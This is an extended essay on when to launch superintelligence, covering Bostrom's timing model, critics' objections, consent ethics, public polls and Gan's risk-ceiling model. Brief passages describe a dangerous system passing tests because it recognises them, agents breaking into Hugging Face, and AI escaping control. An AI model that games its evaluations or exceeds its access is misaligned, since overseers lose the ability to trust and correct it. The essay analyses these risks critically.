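Bostrom also adjusts for risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either kill them or slightly more than double the years they have left. Economists describe this by saying that each additional year is worth less than the one before. Bostrom uses a standard formula in which the value of x years, discounted and adjusted for quality, is proportional to x^(1 − γ). A higher γ means that the value of each additional year falls faster. Studies of how people choose between lifespans suggest a γ of about 0.15 to 0.35, and he mostly uses 0.26.

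Setting γ to 0.26 makes little difference. In a simple choice between 40 certain years of life and a gamble on 1,400, it lowers the highest acceptable risk of immediate death from 97% to 93%. In Bostrom's fuller models, it lengthens the waits and makes immediate launch best in fewer cases, but the general pattern stays the same.

That γ is open to doubt, because the studies covered ordinary human lifespans and nobody has experience of choosing between 40 years and 1,400. If γ were close to 1, the acceptable risk in the same plain choice would drop to a few per cent, and at 1 or above the formula would rule out any gamble that might kill the person at once. Bostrom notes that the results of a related model by the economist Charles Jones are very sensitive to this kind of assumption.

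### Moving fast, then pausing

In the model so far, developers could launch a superintelligence today, and safety research always advances at the same rate. In a more detailed version, Bostrom splits the time before launch into two phases. During the first, nobody has a system capable enough to launch, so researchers study weaker ones and hope their methods will carry over. In the second, the system exists, and the developer decides how long to hold it back.

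Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, and slower for several more years, after which only difficult basic research is left. Under these assumptions, the best plan is usually to wait a few months or years after the system exists and then launch it.

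If developers can also control the first phase, shortening it is often best. Bostrom's slogan for this strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, where the system would take five years to build by default, the best launch date is 1.3 years from now.

The strategy depends on the burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes rather than measures. It seems plausible that people learn more from a real system than from a theory about one. But a system capable enough for them to learn a lot from may also be dangerous to study, as OpenAI found with the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

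Self-improving systems complicate Bostrom's pause, which gives researchers a finished system to examine. If the developer keeps using that system to design its successor, researchers will soon have a different and stronger system to examine, so the developer would have to stop that use as well to benefit from the pause. The advice to hurry through the first phase is harder to defend, because it gives up safety research now in return for a later pause that competitors may not allow.

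Conditions outside the laboratory also affect the best length of a pause. Bostrom thinks nearly superintelligent systems are at first more likely to raise death rates, for instance through new weapons, than to lower them, because new medicines need trials and time to spread. That favours short pauses. A treatment for ageing that didn't depend on superintelligence would favour longer ones. If people expected a treatment within five years that would slow age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year wait might lead to no more deaths than a wait of less than ten years does now.

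Several critics have complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment for ageing is, although it could change the recommended wait by decades. The complaint is fair, since the paper has separate tables for many other assumptions. He has replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, and that if weaker AI systems speed it up, this is one more reason to pause late instead of early.

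### Letting test results decide

A fixed launch date makes little sense if developers expect to learn more before then, so Bostrom adds safety tests to his model. At the start, the developer doesn't know whether the risk of catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and treats all seven as equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its chance of causing catastrophe.

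One test result can change the estimated risk a great deal. The seven starting risks average 50%. A pass on the first test lowers that average to about 20%, because the riskiest systems would probably have failed, and a second pass lowers it to about 12%. A failure on the first test raises it to about 80%. These figures leave out the safety work done between tests. The tests are poor at separating similar risks, since a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time.

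In this situation, the developer needs a policy that specifies in advance how each run of test results would affect the decision. Under the best policy in the model, the developer usually launches within a year or two if the system started out fairly safe, and waits longer if it keeps failing tests. This policy does better than any fixed delay, but the measured gain is small because Bostrom assumes infrequent and rather crude tests. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

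The larger worry is that a dangerous system might pass as often as a safe one, for example because it can tell when it is being tested. A pass would then not change the probability that the system is safe, and a developer reassured by it would launch too early. Making tests harder to fool might therefore be a better use of time than running more of them.

### Who gains from speed

The best time to launch varies widely between people. In the simple model with k = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, somebody who expects to live ten more years should want a launch within a month, while somebody who expects to live sixty more should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom points out that poor or miserable people also have less to lose and more to gain from a gamble on a much better life.

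Many philosophers think that society should give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view makes the best launch date earlier than his other calculations suggest. One objection he considers is that people who have reached about seventy have already had a full life and can't claim much more, which would give more weight to the young and favour waiting. He suspects that people who think this confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

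That is a good reply to anyone who thinks old people don't value their lives. It is a weaker argument for launching earlier, because it assumes that the old and the poor would get the treatments. Bostrom sets aside the question of which people and countries would benefit most. If rich people got the new medicine decades before everyone else, the worst off would share the full risk of an early launch but receive much less of the benefit, so prioritarians would have less reason to hurry. Bostrom also leaves out the possibility that AI could make people's lives worse than death, for instance by giving a few people permanent power over the rest.

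### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways that even a well-timed pause might do harm in practice. For example, AI work might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes if governments exempt national security. Signatories to a treaty might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while training is paused, so that AI advances in one dangerous leap when training resumes.

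Other dangers of a pause are political. If it comes too early, or if people demand one and no disaster follows, the public may ignore later warnings. A campaign for a pause could provoke a backlash from the industry or turn some supporters violent. Bad rules could produce paperwork without reducing any risk, and a long halt might deepen a recession. During a pause, the world would also remain exposed to the dangers of existing AI and to other threats that a better system might have helped with.

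He also worries that a pause might never end, because whoever controls the launch may always prefer to put it off a little longer. The timing rule itself doesn't have this problem. If developers apply it again a year later, the risk is lower and the remaining wait is shorter, so they eventually launch. If research stalled, under the rule they would launch at once unless the risk was above 97%. But the people in charge might not follow such a rule, and a government could set a standard that no system would ever meet.

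Bostrom gives no probabilities for the dangers he lists, so the list can't show that pausing is a mistake on balance. Some of the dangers are unlikely to occur together. A pause too weak to stop foreign laboratories probably won't produce a worldwide police state, and one strict enough to last forever would leave little room for secret work. He grants that even a failed campaign for a pause could do good, for example by bringing more money into safety research.

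The list does help compare different kinds of pause. Bostrom is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses part of its lead for extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months at most and finds it unclear who is ahead. A government ban could last longer, but with a greater risk of lasting too long, and a worldwide ban increases both the possible length and the danger. He sees some promise in a short agreement between close rivals, such as the United States and China, to stop large training runs while inspectors check that the biggest computing centres are idle.

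### People who don't exist yet

The most common objection to Bostrom's model is that it counts only people now alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls this out of character for Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasized the far future. He accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey tactic", which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one would be that hurrying follows from certain assumptions.

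In response to such criticism, Bostrom has said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated ethics and thinks it useful to work out each part separately. That is a normal way to do philosophy, and his subtitle does refer to existing people. But in his abstract he says that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. Readers who stop at the abstract will miss that condition, so Haggstrom's complaint is partly justified.

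Haggstrom is also appalled that immediate launch can come out best even when the risk is 95%. In the basic model this happens only if safety research lowers the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, so waiting achieves almost nothing. In that model, never launching is best only if the risk is above 97% and research can't lower it, whereas most people would probably refuse to launch at a much lower risk.

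Even moderate concern for later generations changes the results a lot. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for everyone who might come after them. With a starting risk of 50% and k = 0.1, they could then wait about 20 years instead of 9.5, and the risk at launch would be about 7% instead of 19%.

On the fully impersonal view, ordinary deaths hardly affect the timing, and the main danger of waiting is that something else might destroy civilization first. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that a year of research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point. Natural disasters such as asteroids add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, so delay would be an easy choice if they were the only other threat. But engineered diseases and other human inventions are much more dangerous, and he concludes that delay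 is worthwhile only if research lowers the AI risk by more than a year's delay raises all the others.

If we replace ordinary mortality in the timing rule with h, the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, and assume that a successful launch removes that risk, the best time to launch is when p falls to h/(h + k). With a starting risk of 50% and k = 0.1, the wait is over a century if h includes only natural risks. If h were 0.1% a year, an illustrative figure, the wait would be about 39 years. Both waits are several times as long as the wait on the person-affecting view, so much of the disagreement about delay may come from ethics rather than from different estimates of the danger.

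### What existing people want

A related criticism is that the model leaves out some of what matters to the people it counts. It adds up quality-adjusted years of life, but people also want their children to do well and humanity to continue. Haggstrom doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Overriding that preference for people's own good would be a kind of paternalism. He also objects that the paper doesn't address consent, which comes up later in the surgery comparison.

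Bostrom expects people's concerns for others to roughly cancel out, because old people may want to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may want to hurry for the sake of their parents and grandparents. That seems reasonable within a family, but it doesn't cover the wish for there still to be people in a thousand years, because no opposite wish cancels it.

It is unclear how strong that wish is. Bostrom has pointed out in discussion that governments spend far more on present voters than on distant generations, and others add that birth rates are falling. His critics reply that governments do plan for nuclear waste and the climate many decades ahead, and that someone can care less about future people without being indifferent to extinction. The critics' argument is stronger, because people's tendency to spend money on themselves is weak evidence of whether they would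 accept a gamble with everybody's future.

One critic compares a 97% chance that everyone dies with a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years of life. For an average person, the two are mathematically the same, and Bostrom notes in passing that his measure of risk could stand for the expected share of people killed. Most people would find the second plan monstrous. Yet the first looks worse to anyone who cares about the future at all, because the second leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answers that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the second plan also produces a very unequal outcome. Both differences are real, but neither makes the first plan easier to accept.

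### Would a world run by AI count as a loss?

Some utilitarians attack the impersonal case for delay instead. The argument in Bostrom's 2003 paper works well for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind. But AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own civilization, which might have great moral value if they had experiences or preferences. On this argument, people who want to delay AI for the sake of the far future are relying on a preference for humans that utilitarianism doesn't support, unless they can show that a future run by AI would be worse.

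Some defenders of delay reply that nobody knows whether such systems would feel anything, and that the systems might pursue goals people today would see no value in, while future humans would share much of our biology and culture. Others accept that they value human survival for its own sake, which is consistent but not strictly utilitarian.

Being unsure how good an AI-run future would be doesn't by itself justify speed. Suppose such a future is worth, on average, a fraction v of a human one. Reducing the risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of 1 − v times the original 10 million years. That is 5 million years if v is one half, and still 100,000 if v is 99%. The lives lost to a ten-year delay begin to matter only if the AI future is almost exactly as good as the human one, or better. But if it is even slightly better, the same enormous numbers become reasons to hand the future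 to AI as soon as possible. Because the conclusion can reverse over a difference nobody can measure, the argument is a poor guide to action for either side.

Those who make this argument usually fall back on the interests of people now alive. In one version, a ten-year pause halves a 2% risk of extinction. If AI-assisted medicine could have saved everyone who would die during the pause, waiting would lose about 68 million lives a year, or 680 million in all. That is about 8% of the world's population, in return for a one-point reduction in the risk of losing everyone. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the starting risk. If that risk were 20%, halving it would save a tenth of the population on average, and the same pause would be worthwhile.

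## The surgery comparison: may developers impose the risk on people who have not agreed?

Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to surgery, in reply to people who say that AI companies are playing Russian roulette with everyone's life. He worked out when a launch would lengthen the average life. A surgeon can make the same calculation for an operation, but she still may not operate until the patient agrees. Each comparison is partly right, but the people a launch would put at risk have never agreed to it, as a surgeon's patient must.

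### What the two comparisons get right

Bostrom describes a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live several more months. A bypass operation might kill him or give him many more years in better health. Whether and when he should have it depends partly on his attitude to risk and on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. The comparison is right that refusing treatment isn't safe either. It is also right that the person who runs the risk is the one who stands to gain, which is rare in dangerous projects. A dam, for example, may flood one valley to power a city elsewhere.

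But the patient has months left and the average person has about 40 years, so most people can wait much longer for safer AI than the patient can for a better surgeon. A heart surgeon also knows the odds from thousands of earlier operations, and if this one fails she can do the next one differently. No one has built such an AI before, so its developers have no similar record, and a bad enough failure would leave no one alive for a second attempt.

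Russian roulette captures that finality. Fortune (2026) quotes Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who calls it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let companies play the game with every human being on earth. The odds may be similar, since one bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of death and Amodei put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 25% in 2023, according to Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. But the comparison is misleading in other ways, because the player loses nothing by putting the gun down and his odds don't improve if he waits.

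The surgery comparison also leaves out repeated risk. A patient normally has a bypass once, whereas a self-improving system launches one successor after another. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for continuing AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

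### A patient nobody has asked

Häggström's paper opens with a taxi driver who is annoyed that a bridge is opening and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Sane passengers would refuse. The driver at least asks them, whereas Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his products might put at risk.

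Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, although Bostrom warns in a preface that it leaves out other important factors. Surgeons must treat consent as a requirement rather than weigh it against other factors. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would almost certainly save his life, and a surgeon who operates anyway has assaulted him, even if he recovers. Bostrom notes that people sometimes misunderstand their own interests. Doctors often think this of their patients, but they may only try to change the patient's mind and can't operate if he still refuses.

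Doctors may treat people without their consent in an emergency. If someone arrives unconscious and bleeding, doctors operate without asking, because the patient can't answer and would die before being able to. This exception doesn't apply to AI developers, because they could ask people, and most people would survive a delay long enough to answer. Many have already begun to give their views without being asked.

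Another possible reply is that reasonable people would agree to the risk if they understood the odds. That may be true, but it concerns whether the gamble is fair and worthwhile, and nobody has actually consented. Moral philosophers have proposed several theories of when a person may impose a risk on others without their consent. An invented example makes these theories easier to compare.

Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing everyone soon after launch and a 50% chance of producing treatments that add 40 healthy years to every life. Otherwise, it changes nothing. For the average person, who has 40 years left, the danger shortens life by an expected 0.4 years, and the treatments lengthen it by an expected 20. But a 1% risk is more than 3,000 times Compton's supposed limit, and it amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

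### A right not to be exposed to risk

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by other people's actions. In its simplest form, this right forbids the AI project, but it also forbids driving, since every car journey carries some chance of killing a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. In that form, the right would forbid nearly everything, which makes it useless as a moral rule. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

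One might avoid it by ignoring very small risks. Häggström thinks there must be a cutoff above 10⁻³⁰, since even crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. But no plausible cutoff would allow a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Hansson's own solution, from a 2003 article on the ethics of accepting risk, is that people may override someone's right not to be exposed to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving more or less qualifies, because drivers endanger each other and nearly everyone benefits from the roads.

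On the stated odds, the example project works to the average person's advantage, but it is much less clear that it is equitable. A shareholder in the company and a farmer in Bolivia face the same 1% chance of death, but the shareholder also gets the profits and will probably get the treatments first. Two drivers endanger each other, whereas the farmer has no project that endangers the shareholder. A binding promise to supply the treatments everywhere at cost would remove part of this objection, but the farmer would still have no say in whether the project goes ahead.

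David McCarthy, another philosopher who defends a right against risk, accepts that people may sometimes infringe it but argues that they should then compensate those they expose. American regulators value preventing one statistical death at more than $10 million, so at their rate compensation for a 1% risk of death would be over $100,000 per person. Even at a tenth of that, compensating eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, most of the world's annual output. No company could pay that in advance. The project's benefits would have to serve as the compensation, but people would receive them only if the project worked, and the worst failure would leave nobody alive to claim compensation.

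### Judging by prospects or by outcomes

Contractualists such as T. M. Scanlon hold that an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. They test this by comparing individuals' complaints one at a time, without adding them up, so a million headaches can't outweigh one death.

Contractualists disagree about what a person exposed to risk can complain of. In a 2015 article on social risk, Johann Frick argues that each person's prospects at the time of the decision are what matter. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a permanent limp. With the other, each child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and otherwise escapes unharmed. Frick thinks the second vaccine is the right choice, even though about 1,000 children will die, because any parent thinking only of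 their own child would probably choose it.

The example project does well by this standard. Even a 20-year-old with 60 years left to live loses only 0.6 years on average from the danger and gains 20 from the treatments, so nobody's prospects are worse than if the project never launched.

But suppose it could launch two years later and halve the risk to 0.5%. The 20-year-old would gain about 0.3 years from the delay, since he is very unlikely to die in the meantime. An 85-year-old has perhaps a one in five chance of dying during those two years and missing the expected gain of 20 years, so she would lose about four years. Her complaint against waiting is therefore about fifteen times as strong as the young man's complaint against hurrying. Contractualists don't add complaints together, so the far larger number of young people doesn't change the result.

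This result may be awkward for anyone who hoped that contractualism would protect people from an unwanted gamble. It depends on the treatments reaching an 85-year-old and working as well for her as for anyone else. Contractualists also don't have to measure complaints only in years. They can say that a person killed by a company's product has a more serious complaint than a person who misses a treatment that didn't exist when she fell ill.

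Frick adds that each stage of a plan must be justifiable to everyone on the information available by then. A team that discovers alarming behaviour halfway through an AI project can't justify continuing by saying that everyone's prospects looked good at the start.

In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon judged risks by their outcomes. On that view, a person who dies has the same complaint whether the chance of death was one in ten or one in a million. The probability affects only how much care others should have taken. In the vaccine case, this favours the option that leaves children with a limp, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than any child with a limp. Scanlon has since moved toward Frick's position, partly because the older view makes it hard to justify ordinary risks such as air travel, where a few people will certainly die.

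The outcome version seems likely to forbid the example project, but comparing the years lost isn't enough to show that it does. The average person loses 40 years if the launch goes wrong, and also loses 40 years if the developers abandon a project that would have worked. The complaint against launching is therefore stronger only if being killed is worse than not being rescued.

Some philosophers therefore multiply the worst complaint in each outcome by the chance of that outcome. Strangely, this method favors a project with a 1% chance of killing everybody over one that is certain to kill a random 1% of people. The second project is certain to leave some people with the gravest complaint, while the first has a 99% chance of leaving nobody with a complaint. But, as in the similar comparison about Bostrom's 97%, only the second project is sure to leave survivors. It is hard to explain why extinction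 would be especially bad by considering only individual complaints.

### Causing deaths by launching and allowing them by waiting

If a launch goes wrong, the developers have killed people, whereas if they wait, they have merely failed to save people who die of cancer and heart disease. Most people, and many philosophers, think causing a death is worse than allowing one. A surgeon who kills a patient by operating against the patient's will has done something much worse than one who declines to attempt a risky new procedure.

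How much worse causing a death has to be than allowing one depends on what the delay achieves. About 62 million people die every year. If the example project had a 50% chance of ending all these deaths at once, which is more generous than the original description, a year's delay would allow 31 million deaths on average. If the delay reduced the risk from 1% to 0.9%, it would also prevent an average of 8 million deaths caused by the launch. Someone who counts all deaths equally should therefore oppose the delay, but someone who thinks causing a death is more than about four times as bad as allowing one should support it. Few people have a precise ratio, but many would refuse to kill one person to save four, which suggests that their ratio is at least that high.

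The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a rescuer who is hurrying to save five people and finds someone trapped on the road ahead. He may not drive over that person to reach the five. The AI project is easier to justify than this rescue, since everyone it puts at risk might also live longer because of it, while the trapped person gains nothing from the rescue. But a surgeon still does wrong if he operates on a patient who refuses, even when the patient could benefit, so the possible benefit of the project can't make consent unnecessary.

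People who are dying now can fairly object that nobody asked them whether they agreed to wait. If a launch needs everyone's consent because it may kill them, perhaps a delay needs the consent of those who will die during it. But if both needed unanimous consent, neither would be permissible, and the developers have to do one or the other. The usual reply is that a patient has a right to refuse an operation but no right to make a surgeon perform one, especially if it might kill everyone else in the hospital. That seems correct, although it will be little comfort to the people who are dying.

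The distinction gives more support to a company that holds back its own project than to a government that forbids one. A government that stops a willing rescuer does more than allow deaths, because it prevents help from arriving. Still, the police may stop an ambulance that is speeding through a crowd. A government has a strong case for halting a launch if the launch would endanger people who haven't agreed to it, but a much weaker one if it is protecting an industry from competition.

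### The precautionary principle and its conditions

People who want to slow AI often appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious danger can justify protective measures before anyone has proved the danger is real. In its broadest form, the principle forbids any activity that might cause serious harm. The law professor Cass Sunstein has objected that this gives no guidance, because there are risks on every side, including any that the precautions may create. If regulators hold back a new drug until they are sure it is safe, some patients it could have saved will die. Taken literally, the broad principle therefore forbids both approving the drug and delaying it.

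Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, accepts that the broad version fails. In a 2006 article he defends a restricted one, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He borrows three conditions for using this rule from John Rawls. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes that they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic, so that nobody can invoke the rule against an imaginary disaster.

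The example project fails the first condition because its risk is stated as 1%. Actual AI projects easily meet that condition, since informed estimates of their risk differ so much. They probably pass the test of realism too, because their own developers take the danger seriously, though researchers who dismiss the danger would disagree.

The condition about gains is harder. Treatments that might save seriously ill people matter a great deal to them, so the condition fails if the choice is between launching and never launching. If the alternative is to launch in two years, most people would still get most of the benefit, so the condition comes close to holding for the young and healthy, but not for an 85-year-old.

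Sunstein's objection also applies to the requirement that only the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes. As Bostrom warned, a pause leaves the world exposed to other threats and may let less careful developers take over. If waiting could also end in extinction, developers can't use a rule based only on the worst outcomes to choose between waiting and launching.

So the restricted principle supports some delays much better than others. There is a fairly good case for a short delay shared by the leading developers, because a rival is then less likely to launch and most of the benefits survive. The principle does not support a permanent ban, which would give up too many of those benefits. It gives little guidance to a company acting alone until someone estimates what its rivals would do, and that estimate requires the probabilities that the principle was meant to avoid.

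### Who could consent for everyone?

If consent means that each person may refuse, one refusal among eight billion people would stop the project. Häggström, following Hansson, thinks this is unavoidable. A universal veto would have blocked most of the technology that made people richer, but Hansson argues that any weaker arrangement isn't informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical idea of consent doesn't fit here and calls for democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know a good deal about it. In his later reply to Bostrom, he calls for agreement from a solid majority of the world's population.

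A majority vote does not give each person's consent, as a patient's signature does. If 51 of the 100 patients in a ward vote for everyone to have a dangerous operation, the other 49 have still not agreed to it. Societies do accept majority decisions about shared risks, such as where to build a nuclear power station. But these decisions endanger a small part of the population, and courts and later elections can correct them, which would be impossible after human extinction. Nearly a third of the world's people are children, who would have to rely on adults to decide for them, and future generations have no vote at all.

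Governments are the obvious candidates to decide on everyone's behalf, and most of the leading AI companies answer to the US government. It can permit a risk to Americans, but they are only about 4% of the people who would bear that risk. The government's view may not match that of Americans, either. President Trump has argued against slowing AI development because China might pull ahead, and 67% of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

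Some people have asked governments to make public agreement a legal condition of developing superintelligence. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. Tens of thousands of people have since signed.

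Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell's view that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. The text allows both readings because the prohibition has conditions and would be permanent only if nobody could meet them. It doesn't specify who would judge the scientific consensus or how much public support counts as strong. It treats safety and consent as separate requirements, so a company that proved its system safe would still need consent.

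The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), 64% felt that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. In its longer analysis, the institute reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven.

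These figures come from an advocacy group, and the wording of the question may have helped its cause, because it is easy to favour waiting for proof of safety when people aren't told of any drawbacks. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, then overstated the results by saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He counted everyone who didn't endorse the status quo as an opponent, including people with no opinion.

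A poll from a more neutral source, published a year later on October 8, 2026, produced a similar figure. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, asked American adults about the speed of AI development, and 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", as the Los Angeles Times reports. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast". Eight in ten respondents want the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). But they were just as keen for the government to protect workers, so some of those who said "too fast" may have been thinking of their jobs and not of extinction.

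People under 30 were more worried than people over 60. This fits Bostrom's model, in which the young have more to gain from waiting, though few respondents can have had that reasoning in mind.

People can want AI development to slow down without wanting it to stop. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that a majority preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or a hands-off policy.

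None of these polls amounts to consent by the people surveyed, let alone by the rest of the world. A patient's opinion on whether surgery is moving too fast is neither consent to an operation nor refusal of one. But the polls do count against presumed consent. A doctor may assume that an unconscious man wants to be saved, but not if two-thirds of the people like him say they would rather wait. A more useful survey would ask people in many countries whether they would accept a stated risk for a stated benefit, as in the example project.

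### Stop, delay or go on

If people had a right against risk with no exceptions, the developers would have to stop, but so would almost everyone else, because nearly everything people do puts others at some risk. Hansson's version of the right requires a delay until the people exposed have a fair share of the benefits and some say in the decision. A revocable licence from an independent regulator, backed by several governments, would partly meet this requirement. It would fall far short of everyone's consent, but it would be much better than a company approving its own project.

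If being killed is worse than not being rescued, Scanlon's original version comes close to requiring the developers to stop. At the least, they may not launch until they have taken every precaution that isn't too burdensome. The difference between causing and allowing deaths supports a delay for as long as each extra year removes enough of the danger. Gardiner's principle supports a shared delay with an end date.

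Frick's view is the only one that readily allows the example project to go on with care, and it does so because the risk is known to be 1%. Suppose instead that the risk is unknown, and that the treatments arrive in half of the cases where people survive. A launch then improves the 20-year-old's prospects only if the risk is below 25%. The limit is 33% for the average person and about 77% for the 85-year-old, if she has six years left. Estimates for real systems fall on both sides of the first two limits. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% will therefore disagree about whether a young person could reasonably object, and a developer can't settle the matter by citing its own estimate. So on Frick's view too, the developers of a real system should delay until they have evidence that people outside the company can check, after which they may go on without a vote.

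## Gan's 2026 model: what a delay buys when the yield of safety research is unknown

Bostrom's timing rule depends on how fast safety research lowers the danger, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks what a government could promise the public without knowing this rate. He calls the unknown quantity the productivity of safety research, meaning the protection a given amount of research produces.

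The government in Gan's model wants to promise that the monthly chance of humans irreversibly losing control of AI will never exceed a set limit. It also wants to promise that no stage of development will arrive more than a set number of months late, so that a rival can't overtake. If safety research is productive, a short delay is enough to bring the risk under the limit. If it is weak, that could take years and break the second promise. The government has to commit before it knows how productive the research is.

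Both promises come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by a group that forecasts AI development. It sets out four options for the US government:

- a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research
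- a limit on each company's risk, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, which outside assessors would judge

The group thinks the risk limit would be best if assessors could assess risk well, because the other three limits restrict things only loosely related to danger.

### Danger per month and danger per step

Gan works out what a delay does by separating two kinds of danger, following a distinction Bostrom drew in 2014. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. It builds up over time because each month gives the model another chance to escape control. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes.

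Suppose a company needs ten steps to reach its goal. Each step carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and each month with a model in use carries another 0.1%. At one step a month, the total risk is about 6%, with 5% from the steps and 1% from the months. At half that speed, the months contribute 2%, so the total rises to about 7%. A six-month pause would only postpone the steps, and the model would stay in use throughout, so the total would be about 6.6%. Half speed is therefore safer than full speed only if somebody uses the ten extra months to cut the total risk by more than a seventh.

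In the model, safety research does this by building up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers both kinds of danger in the same proportion:

monthly hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and v is the speed of progress. When a company slows down, v falls but reaching a given capability takes proportionately longer, so the total step hazard stays the same while the state hazard accumulates for more months. During a pause, v is zero and only the state hazard remains. The danger halves each time S grows by about 0.69.

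### Seventeen months of work

Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means about a 94% chance of catastrophe within one month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or a chance of 4.8%, divided among three companies. The danger therefore has to fall by a factor of 57:

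2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57 ≈ 2^5.8

That is 5.8 halvings. If a company put all its computing into safety research, and the research were as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole job about 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the 18 it would need anyway plus the 12 that a rival would supposedly need to catch up. So the research must be at least 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as assumed. If it were half as productive, the job would take more than 34 months, and the company could not keep both promises on any schedule.

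Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it is based on the company using all its computing for safety for the full 30 months, which would leave none for developing the model.

### Learning first, then catching up

Gan then describes a plan that a company could actually carry out, which he calls learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the company develops no stronger AI and uses all its computing for safety research. It then follows its original development schedule, a year late. Computing doubles every six months in the scenario, so the company has four times as much at each stage of development as it would have had without the delay. Development therefore needs only 12.5% of its computing instead of 50%, and the remaining 87.5% can still go to safety research.

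This plan keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the model doesn't show whether a workable plan exists. At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe over the whole period. At the assumed productivity, it leaves a 2% risk, compared with 75% at full speed.

Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI services over five years. They get nothing for the first 30 months, and the total loss is small only because most of the value comes later, when computing has grown and normal service has resumed. In the model, the company's computing keeps growing at the usual rate whatever happens, but a company without customers for two and a half years would have trouble paying for new computers. The plan relies on that growth to catch up with little loss, so it would probably need public money or very patient investors.

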